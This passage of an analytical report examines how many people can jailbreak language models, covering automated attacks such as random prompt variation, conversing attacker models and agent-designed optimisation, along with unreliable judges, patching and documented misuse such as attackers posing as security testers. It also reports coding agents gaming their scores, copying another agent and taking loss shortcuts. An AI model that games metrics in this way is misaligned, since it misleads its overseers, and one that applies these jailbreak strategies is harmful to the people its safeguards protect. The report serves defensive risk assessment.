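These results seem to conflict with AISI's statement that it had broken every system it tested. Part of the explanation is that AISI's experts were better placed than most bounty hunters. Davies says his team also worked with Anthropic on the constitutional classifiers and found several attacks, which the two organisations then fixed together. AISI's statement also dates from December 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody, including government testers, had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If AISI was among those testers, its perfect record may have ended with that model.

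### Why the same model can be both easy and hard to break

In AISI's comparisons, the time an expert took to find a strong universal jailbreak also varied widely by developer, subject and type of access.

| What differs | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, both models tested on biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Subject, same model | 10 minutes for a subject other than biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
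| Access to the weights | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

The largest gap, about 30-fold, is between subjects, and it comes from a single model. Someone who jailbreaks that model to get abusive jokes or advice on petty fraud may have done only what takes an expert ten minutes, and might still fail to get an answer about a dangerous virus.

Davies thinks this explains much of the public confusion about jailbreaks. A developer publishes evidence that its new model is robust on a narrow group of dangerous requests, and within hours people post toxic output from it on social media. The evidence and the posts can both be accurate, because the developer's best defences don't cover the requests in those posts.

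GPT-5.6 uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model examines the conversation and blocks high-risk answers. Attackers who ask about anything else don't have to get past the slower model.

Defences also vary by subject. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous hacking material. The two sets of cases aren't directly comparable, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising because OpenAI wants programmers to use its models to find and fix flaws in code, and an attacker may ask for nearly the same thing. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous have far fewer innocent uses, so a developer can block them without annoying many customers. The Amazon researchers who jailbroke Fable 5 exploited this overlap by asking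 it for repairs instead of a security review.

Safeguards can miss some requests even within a well-guarded subject. AISI found that models answered some of its malicious requests without any jailbreak. Someone who knows a subject well but has no talent for jailbreaking might find such a gap by asking many specific questions. That may be enough if they are missing only one piece of information, though it won't give them a universal jailbreak.

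### Models whose safeguards anyone can remove

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over safeguards. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the extra filters, and cheap, basic techniques can undo its training to refuse. The developer can't recall a faulty copy or fix it remotely.

Removing a model's refusals takes a different skill from talking a chatbot into answering. It requires a suitable computer, some programming and the ability to follow published instructions on altering a model. But only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the altered copy and ask their questions directly.

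Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less to reveal once its refusals are gone. In December 2025 AISI cited early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but was unsure how well it would work in practice. In October 2026 AISI reported tests on open-weight protein models, which work with biological data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects didn't necessarily last after further training by someone with the weights. An attacker might therefore be able to restore the missing knowledge, though that takes suitable data and more expertise than switching off a filter.

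Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is fairly small. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The hours that experts need to break a well-defended closed model therefore matter most during those months, when no open model can do the same work. After that, an attacker can get similar help from an open model without a jailbreak. AISI hopes that defenders will use the delay to prepare.

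## Tests in which software does the searching

The UK testers who wrote an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a guarded system were experts, but other people could run a similar program without knowing how it works. Automation could therefore let many more people find jailbreaks. Whether it does depends on what the operator must still provide and how well the program works against well-defended models.

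### Ten thousand random variations

The simplest programs send one request repeatedly with small random changes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried this with 159 harmful requests on leading models of the time. Their program scrambled letters, randomly changed capitalization and added typos. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful, and the program stopped at the first harmful reply or after 10,000 versions of the request.

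Within that limit, the program got harmful information from GPT-4o on 89% of the requests, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78% and from Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50%. When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, Sonnet answered 0.6% of them and Gemini answered none. Many requests needed far fewer than 10,000 tries. A limit of 100 tries on GPT-4o cost about $9 and was enough for half of the requests.

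The success rate rose so regularly that a formula could describe it. If ASR is the share of requests that succeed within N tries, then

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rose from 41% after 100 tries to 78% after 10,000, which gives a b of about 0.28. Ten times as many tries therefore cut the left side almost in half. The formula would predict about 88% after 100,000 tries, although Hughes and colleagues didn't test that many. An attacker can keep buying a higher success rate, but each further step costs ten times as much as the last.

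This kind of search doesn't produce a jailbreak that the attacker can pass on. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time, and they found no pattern that distinguished the successful prompts from the failures. The attacker has to start a new search for each request.

Expertise made the search much more efficient. Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with a known technique, in which the prompt opens with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The technique alone worked on only 6.3% of requests to Sonnet, but the combination cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

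The researchers turned off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models because an attacker would do the same. Attackers can't turn off a provider's account monitoring, though, and thousands of garbled versions of one request would presumably be easy to notice.

### Models that converse with their targets

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used conversation instead of random changes. They gave written instructions and a harmful goal to four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. Each reasoning model then talked to nine target models for ten turns per request, without human help.

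The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, later updated) repeats this figure. With ten turns per conversation, each request had 360 chances to succeed. The share of all replies that got the highest score was far lower, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime, partly because the attackers opened with harmless questions.

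Success rates varied widely by model. At least one of the four attackers succeeded on 90% of the requests with DeepSeek-V3, 61% with GPT-4o, 34% with o4-mini and under 3% (two out of 70) with Claude 4 Sonnet. Conversation clearly helped on the weaker models, since DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to only about 4% of the requests when the researchers asked directly.

The choice of attacker mattered almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often disclosed its tactics to the target, and sometimes it mixed up the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 often refused to continue once it had succeeded.

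Hagendorff and colleagues say their method takes no technical expertise. But they had refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive pretesting and included a list of persuasion strategies, which the models mostly followed. Much of the skill therefore came from the experts who wrote that page of instructions. A novice can reuse the page, but the study doesn't show how well a novice's own instructions would work.

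Other attackers that converse with their target take much more preparation. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 87.3% on four models with an attacker that chooses among 40 persuasion techniques. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful conversations. The 2024 survey covers other trained attackers with only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and describes them as demonstrating "the democratization of frontier model attacks". A model that small takes little computing power to run, but somebody who understands machine learning has to train it first. These results are better evidence that novices could use an attacker than that they could build one.

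### Choosing among known jailbreaks

A person who copies a published jailbreak has to work out which of the many available suits the target. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) automated this choice for an imagined attacker with no expertise.

Researchers gave a program 70 known jailbreaks and treated the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The program started by choosing at random. Whenever a jailbreak got a harmful answer, the program became more likely to choose it again, though it still tried the others occasionally. It learned from 9,036 requests, and the researchers then tested it on 1,239 new ones.

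The targets were 15 open-weight models. With five different jailbreaks per request, the best version of the program succeeded 97% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the strongest single jailbreak. But the models answered about 44% of the requests with no jailbreak, so much of the 97% reflects easy targets or mild requests. In another test, the program had only the ten weakest jailbreaks and succeeded about half the time, which is only slightly better than asking outright.

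The result on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b is better evidence that the program itself helped. One of the jailbreaks that did best on other models worked only 6% of the time here. The program found less obvious choices and succeeded 49% of the time. A novice who copied the most popular jailbreak would probably have given up.

Software can also make the request sound more expert. Shukla and colleagues had LLMs rewrite simple requests in technical language. Without any jailbreak, the target models answered 50% of the technical requests and 39% of the simple ones. This fits FAR.AI's finding that precise questions sometimes get an answer without a jailbreak.

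The program needs thousands of practice requests, which could get an attacker's account suspended on a commercial service. An attacker can avoid this by practising on a similar open model. Practising on a smaller Gemma model gave an 87% success rate on a larger one, compared with 89% when practising on the larger model directly. Practice on a small Llama model carried over much less well to Grok, a commercial model, where the attack succeeded 21% of the time. That figure is uncertain because results on Grok varied with the settings and the time of day.

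### Agents that design new attacks

In these studies, people devised the attacks and software applied or selected them. *Claudini* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents (models that write and run programs) designed the attack methods.

All the methods were forms of white-box optimisation. Each one searches for a short string that makes a model produce a reply the attacker has chosen. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to give that reply, and a loss of zero means the reply is certain. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published methods, the losses these had achieved and a script for testing new methods with a fixed amount of computation. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a method, tested it, read the result and tried again, typically about 100 times.

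One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. In a test with 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the agent's best method got the model to label 80% of them as safe, compared with 48% for the best published method. A separate run, in which the agent had no access to the first run's findings, produced a similar gain. An attacker who got past this filter would still have to get a harmful answer from the model behind it.

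The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The injected text had to make it reply "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The agents had developed their methods on unrelated models with random text as the target, so the methods carried over to a new model and a new task. They still needed the new model's internal numbers to compute each string.

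The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. With the whole library, Opus 4.6 reduced the loss to 0.12 on one test model. When the researchers supplied only one early method and internet access, the best loss was 2.12, worse than the 1.70 that ordinary automatic tuning achieved with a published method. Even then, Opus found another published method online and used it. GPT-5.5 did worse than Opus, at 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

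Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways for a search to escape when it got stuck. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may have limited the agents, since they could test only complete attacks, not half-formed ideas. This is possible, but the experiment didn't test a different set-up.

The agents also needed supervision, because they sometimes did things that a novice might have mistaken for progress. After about 95 attempts in one run, Claude began breaking the rules, for example by making its strings longer than the limit, which improved its score on the practice request but didn't help on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better attack method, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 copied from a Claude agent working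 on the same computers, so the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point.

### What the operator still has to supply

| Program | Targets | Reported success | Cost or effort | What the operator supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation (Hughes and colleagues) | Mostly commercial models from 2024 | 50% to 89% on the three models above | $9 for up to 100 tries per request on GPT-4o | A simple script, paid access, a judge model and people to check its verdicts |
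| Conversing model (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Nine commercial and open-weight models | 3% to 90%, depending on the target | Ten turns per conversation; "inexpensive", according to the paper | Pretested instructions, a suitable attacking model and judge models |
| Automated choice (Shukla and colleagues) | 15 open-weight models, with a small test on Grok | 97% with five tries; 21% on Grok | About 9,000 practice requests | 70 working jailbreaks, the practice requests, a judge model and computing |
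| Agent that designs attacks (*Claudini*) | Open-weight models | 80% against a filter; 100% for a harmless injection | About 100 rounds of design, then up to 10^18 arithmetic operations per attack | A library of methods, the target's weights, a computing cluster and supervision |

In all four cases, researchers ran the programs, and nobody tested how many novices could install them, deal with errors and recognise a useful result. The claim that automation lets anyone find vulnerabilities is therefore untested, even for the simplest program. The claim is more plausible for random variation and conversation, which need only a short script or a page of instructions, than for *Claudini*.

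Automation mostly changes who needs the expertise, because a few specialists can build their knowledge into software that everyone else can run. Someone who downloads the software and gets a harmful answer has found something new only in a narrow sense, because the specialists did most of the skilled work.

The choice of targets also makes automation look more powerful than it would be against the best-defended products. Many targets were open-weight models without outer filters, and the commercial ones were from 2025 or earlier. FAR.AI's search failed on two of the best-defended models. AISI's automated technique did work against strong defences, but very experienced attackers built it.

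### How the judge changes the result

Most of these programs use another model as a judge of whether an attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result depends on the judge. They ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests per model, or 150 cases per attack.

They used three ways of judging success:

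- A keyword check counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals.
- A classifier, which other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers, gave each reply a risk score.
- Qwen3-30B followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. It noted whether the reply was a refusal and rated how specific and how convincing it was.

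StrongREJECT's formula for scoring a reply is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. A reply that isn't a refusal scores exactly 0.5 and fails if both ratings are 3, but passes if one of them is 4.

One attack translated the requests into languages that models know less well, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the keyword check, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to Qwen3, so it was the best or the worst of the eight attacks depending on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help an attacker.

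Qwen3 wasn't always the strictest judge. For an attack that used nested fictional scenes, the classifier found no successes, while Qwen3 put the success rate at 37.3%. Nobody has checked Qwen3's verdicts in this study against reliable human verdicts, so its 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate. The study also covers only three small models. But the 31 useless replies are enough to show that 96.0% is badly wrong as a measure of harmful help.

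Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% by the keyword check, 80% by the classifier, 50% by Qwen3 and about 42% when one of the researchers informally read the replies. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it later, but more than half of the successes under the keyword check were probably false.

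If each try has an independent probability p of being counted as a success, the probability of at least one counted success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, whether the successes are real or the judge's mistakes. With p at 1%, this reaches about 60% after 90 tries. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly accepted one reply in 2,000, the judge would report a success on more than 99% of the requests after 10,000 tries at each.

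Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every reply that GPT-4o had flagged. Their rates are therefore fairly trustworthy, although they counted a reply as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information. Hagendorff and colleagues used three models as judges and reserved the top score for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, but the judges agreed only moderately. Shukla and colleagues used a single model, which judged 94.71% of a set of labelled examples correctly. With five tries per request, even a small share of false successes could add noticeably to the 97%. The program that repaired 729 of 766 failed prompts on GPT-3.5 also depended on a model's ratings.

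None of these judges can confirm that dangerous instructions would work. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers by hand but couldn't rule out that others were made up. A claim that anyone can jailbreak a model may mean only that anyone can stop it from refusing, which is much easier than getting reliable help with something dangerous.

### What defenders gain from the same search

Developers can run these programs on their own models before release. Unlike attackers, they don't risk having their accounts suspended, and they can read a closed model's internal numbers, which the methods in *Claudini* require.

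*Claudini* argues that nobody should consider a new defence robust until it has survived a search of this kind. Its result on Meta-SecAlign-70B supports this. The model resisted 18% of the injections when tested with the best published method, but none when tested with the agents' best methods. Surviving an agent's search wouldn't prove much, however. *Claudini* cites an earlier benchmark on a different kind of attack, in which the best agents broke 75% of the puzzle-like defences but only 21% of real-world ones.

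Developers can also use a short automated search to estimate how often an attacker who can run a longer one would succeed. Hughes and colleagues used results from the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after as many as 10,000, and their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The predictions tended to be too low for the most vulnerable models, though, so a developer who relied on them could underestimate the danger.

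Automated searches can show how weak a defence is, but no published study appears to have measured how much harder a model became to jailbreak after its developer fixed what a search had found. The closest evidence is the success of Anthropic's filters, which suggests that machine-written attacks are useful training material but doesn't show what searching for new ones would add. Attacks that randomly vary a prompt may be especially hard to defend against, because the successful prompts have no common feature to block. The developer would have to make the model less sensitive to odd spelling in general, or detect attackers by how many attempts they make.

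## How many people could find such flaws, and how many could do harm with them

Nobody has counted the people who could find a flaw in a language model. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

finders = users × share who try × share who succeed

Here, a finder is anyone who works out a jailbreak without copying it, even if somebody else found it earlier.

The number of users is the easiest to estimate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). OpenAI had announced more than a billion active users two months earlier, but The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says this total also covered other products, such as the programming tool Codex. Neither figure includes people who use only other companies' models, so an estimate of one to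 two billion users across all companies seems reasonable.

Nobody has published the other two numbers, and both depend heavily on the target.

### An easy target and a hard one

Getting a popular chatbot to write an abusive joke is an easy target. If 1% of 1.2 billion users try this in a given year, and a fifth of them succeed with an idea of their own, 2.4 million people would find such a flaw that year.

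A hard target would be a universal jailbreak for the most dangerous requests on one of the best-defended models. Far fewer people would make a serious attempt at this, since it might take tens of hours. If one user in 100,000 did, that would be 12,000 people, about half the number of red-teamers Gray Swan claims as members.

Anthropic's two large tests of its filters are the best guide to the share who succeed. One of the 339 participants in the public demo found a universal jailbreak, and none of the 183 active participants in the earlier bounty did, for a combined rate of about 0.2%. Newer filters are probably stronger, so suppose the share is 0.1%. That gives an estimate of 12 finders.

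The table shows how far each answer moves when the guesses change.

| What changes | Easy target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 million | 12 |
| Users: 1 billion to 2 billion | 2 million to 4 million | 10 to 20 |
| Share who try: 0.1% to 5% (easy), 0.0001% to 0.01% (hard) | 240,000 to 12 million | 1 to 120 |
| Share who succeed: 5% to 50% (easy), 0.01% to 1% (hard) | 600,000 to 6 million | 1 to 120 |
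| All three together | 50,000 to 50 million | 0.1 to 2,000 |

The highest estimate is 1,000 times the lowest for the easy target and 20,000 times the lowest for the hard one. The number of users matters little by comparison. The two ranges still don't overlap, so if they are roughly right, the difference between the targets is larger than the uncertainty about either.

The highest figures are also less likely than they look, because the share of people who succeed tends to fall as the share who try rises. The people who already try are mostly the keenest. If ten times as many people tried, most of the newcomers would have less patience and practice.

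Developers could replace one of these guesses with a measurement, because they can see which accounts repeatedly set off their filters. They could publish the number of such accounts without revealing anything about the methods used.

Contest success rates are a poor basis for estimating how many users could find flaws. In the Immersive Labs game, 88% of players beat at least one level and 1.6% beat all ten. Applied to 1.2 billion users, the first rate gives more than a billion finders and the second gives 19 million. But everyone in the game had chosen to play, so these rates describe people who try, not all users. They also apply to a 2023 game, not to a current product.

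### One success is enough

A developer who wants to know whether anyone will break a model needs a different calculation. The formula for repeated tries at one request also works for separate people. If n people try independently and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a typical person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a model successfully. If 1,000 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With 10,000 people it is 63%, and with 30,000 it is 95%. A developer could therefore watch hundreds of ordinary people fail and still be almost certain to face a successful attack if 30,000 people try.

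If the developer makes the model ten times harder to break, the chance that at least one of 30,000 people succeeds falls from 95% to 26%. But it returns to 95% if 300,000 people try.

For the hard target in the table, the central guesses of 12,000 people and a 0.1% success rate make at least one success practically certain. The lowest estimate, 0.1 finders, gives about a 10% chance of at least one. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a given well-defended model will have any finders.

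The average can also hide a few people who are much more likely to succeed. Suppose three of the 30,000 are certain to succeed and nobody else has any chance. The average p is still 0.0001, but somebody will break the model. Testing a random sample of users would almost certainly miss all three.

### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that one person's failure doesn't affect the next person's chances, which is often wrong because people read the same forums and try the same tricks. If 30,000 people try only the same 100 published ideas, and each idea has one chance in 10,000 of working on a new model, the chance that any of them works is about 1%. Adding more people would not raise that chance, because they would be repeating the same 100 experiments.

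The attempts also target the same model, so their outcomes are not independent. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of having no flaw that people can find, and otherwise has one that each person has a one in 5,000 chance of finding. Each person's overall chance of success is still one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 30,000 people succeeds is now about 50%, because half the time there is no flaw they can find.

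Cooperation can raise a crowd's chances above what the formula predicts. When people share prompts that almost work, as the leading HackAPrompt teams did, others can improve them, and everyone is more likely to succeed than they would be alone. A crowd that only repeats old failures will do worse than the formula predicts.

### What patches and bans change

A patch limits how long a discovery is useful. If people find new jailbreaks at random times, on average one every 60 days, and each works for 15 days before the developer blocks it, at least one will be working about 22% of the time. If each works for 60 days, the figure rises to 63%. The share of time with at least one working jailbreak is 1 − e^(−T/G), where T is how long each jailbreak works and G is the average gap between discoveries. A developer can therefore lower this share by patching faster, even if the rate of discovery stays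 the same.

Account bans reduce the number of tries each person gets. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the latest published Gray Swan contest succeeded 0.5% of the time. If each try independently had that chance of success, someone who made 585 tries, the contest average, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone banned after 20 tries would have a 10% chance. These figures are only illustrations, because real attackers differ in ability, but bans should work best against methods that need many tries.

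They work less well against people with a supply of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on somebody's account. The attacker wrote a tool that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them, so the attacker's messages were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

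### Repeating what somebody else found

Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, other people can use it without the skill to discover one. They only need to find the page, copy the text and add their own request.

JailbreakChat, a public website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, made it very easy to find jailbreaks other people had written. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), people uploaded prompts that would work with many different harmful requests, and the site added them after brief vetting. Users voted for prompts that worked and against ones that didn't, and could change their votes later. The most popular prompts appeared near the top.

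The site therefore saved its users the work of inventing a jailbreak and of choosing one. The votes were an imperfect guide, though, because a popular jailbreak could stay near the top for some time after it had stopped working.

The number of people who could repeat a jailbreak may be very large. If one in 1,000 ChatGPT users looked for a published jailbreak for a hard target, and a tenth of those people got one to work, 120,000 people could use one, compared with 12 finders. These numbers are also guesses, and they apply only if somebody has published a jailbreak that still works. But they show why publishing a single jailbreak can matter more than whether there are 12 finders or 120.

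### How long published jailbreaks keep working

There is only poor evidence on how many people could find such flaws or do harm with them, mostly because researchers have measured related things instead. Shen and colleagues, for example, tracked large groups of similar prompts in 2023 and found that they circulated for an average of 208 days, but people can keep sharing a prompt long after it stops working.

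A prompt can stop working within days, as Kevin Liu's first Bing prompt did. But some blocked jailbreaks from 2023 worked again after small changes in wording, so a technique may still work after a particular prompt that uses it has been blocked.

People who write jailbreaks seem to have kept adapting. Shen and colleagues found that the average jailbreak prompt was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt, and that jailbreaks often grew longer when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. People may have been adding text to get around each new defence. Longer prompts are just as easy to paste, though they cost slightly more to send.

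Prompt injections on web pages can last without anyone sharing them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines injections in pages from an October 2025 web crawl, and checks archived copies of those pages from three, six and twelve months earlier to see how long the injections had been there. This doesn't measure how long the injections keep working.

Most of the injections on the web hardly worked. In tests on different kinds of model, the injections succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models accounted for 50 of those successes, and their rate was 4.2%, compared with 0.6% for closed models. The closed models also detected the injection in about a quarter of their trials. Counting the injections on the web would therefore greatly overstate how many people have written one that works on a current model.

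A better study would send the same published jailbreaks to the same products every week and record when each one stopped working. This would measure T in the patching formula directly, but only for hosted models, because developers can't patch downloaded copies.

### A network with three levels of skill

The clearest example of people exploiting jailbreaks they didn't find is a network Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

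Information Security Buzz describes three tiers in the group: creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who generated the forbidden content. The group got into customers' accounts with login details the customers had accidentally exposed online, changed what the AI services would do, and resold access. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, the results included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

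The creators needed programming skill and some knowledge of how the service's safeguards worked, while the users only had to describe the picture they wanted. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and neither account gives the number of users. But this division of labour is likely when only a few people can find a flaw that many want to use.

Advertisements for illicit access to models are unreliable evidence of how many people have it, because sellers don't always provide what they advertise. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' messages to a different model. It also installed software that stole customers' Anthropic login details, and sold those details to other resellers.

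### What the documented attackers knew

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign by a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations.

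The cover story took little skill, since the attacker described earlier, who had almost no hacking ability, used much the same one. The expertise was in the system GTG-1002 built around the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools, so that Claude could run the tools itself, read the results and decide what to do next. A novice who copied the cover story would still have lacked this system.

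In their analysis for Anthropic, Guru and colleagues also looked at 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. The highest-scoring accounts stood out more for asking Claude to help inside networks the attackers had already broken into than for technical skill.

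The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts they had plenty of detail on, and the sample misses skilled attackers who avoided detection, so it may make skill look less important than it is. The risk score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded.

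Some individual cases do involve people with little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding ability who sold ransomware that AI had written. The company's 2026 report goes further, claiming that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its hacking cases support this only in part:

- A French-speaking activist working alone, the same person who ran a campaign on stolen keys, got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. The activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which is software for running websites. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI raising a low-level attacker's abilities, but doesn't show what the person could do without AI.
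- Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. Both were studying computing or communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They were young, but hardly novices.
- A Russian-speaking criminal already had a record of breaking into hotel-booking and financial companies before turning to AI companies.

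Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what share of attackers are novices. They are mostly evidence about hacking with Claude's help, and include little about how the attackers got past Claude's refusals or whether it refused at all.

The Russian-speaking criminal is an exception because this attacker exploited a flaw in other companies' AI products. The attacker planted instructions in an automated system that an AI company used for evaluations, and the system revealed the passwords and keys it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days, adjusting them slightly for each. Repeating the attack took very little time once the attacker had worked it out. The attacker's larger aim was to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

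An influence operation in the Central African Republic shows how someone without technical skill might respond when a model objects to a request. A Russian-speaking media coordinator used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the coordinator renamed them in neutral terms, which was enough to continue. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the coordinator settled for claims from anonymous sources.

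The only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models was one case of somebody copying a model's abilities. Attackers seem to have managed with models that were easier to use for hacking. The small estimate of how many people could find flaws in the hard target therefore doesn't limit how many can do harm, as long as a weaker model is good enough for what they want.

### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

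A jailbroken model may answer less accurately than it would without safeguards, for instance because it has to keep up a role play or work in a code. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines the loss as

jailbreak tax = (U − J) / U

where U is the share of questions the model answers correctly before researchers make it refuse, and J is the share it answers correctly when a jailbreak has got past the refusal. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

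Accuracy on truly dangerous requests is hard to measure because somebody has to know the right answers. The researchers instead made models refuse questions whose answers they could check. In one test, they told the open-weight model LLaMA 3.1 70B to refuse school-level maths problems and multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, then used various jailbreaks to get it to answer them.

The tax depends on the model and the jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for leading models, and the UK AI Security Institute also found little loss of accuracy with its own jailbreaks. An attacker who can choose among several jailbreaks will presumably avoid one that makes the model much worse. The tax is therefore not a reliable protection, particularly against skilled attackers.

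However, multiple-choice tests, which the 2026 paper also uses, only measure whether the model picks the right answer. A novice following its advice would also have to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work.

### A laboratory trial with the filters off

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested that step for biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without LLMs. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

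The participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The models had no safety classifiers enabled, so the trial is a fairly good test of what people gain from a working jailbreak they already have. Disabling classifiers doesn't remove a model's own training to refuse, but the tasks were harmless and participants did get step-by-step instructions for growing cells.

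Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). On the individual tasks, people with LLMs had the clearest advantage in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.059).

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without LLMs and 40% of people with them to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as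 likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

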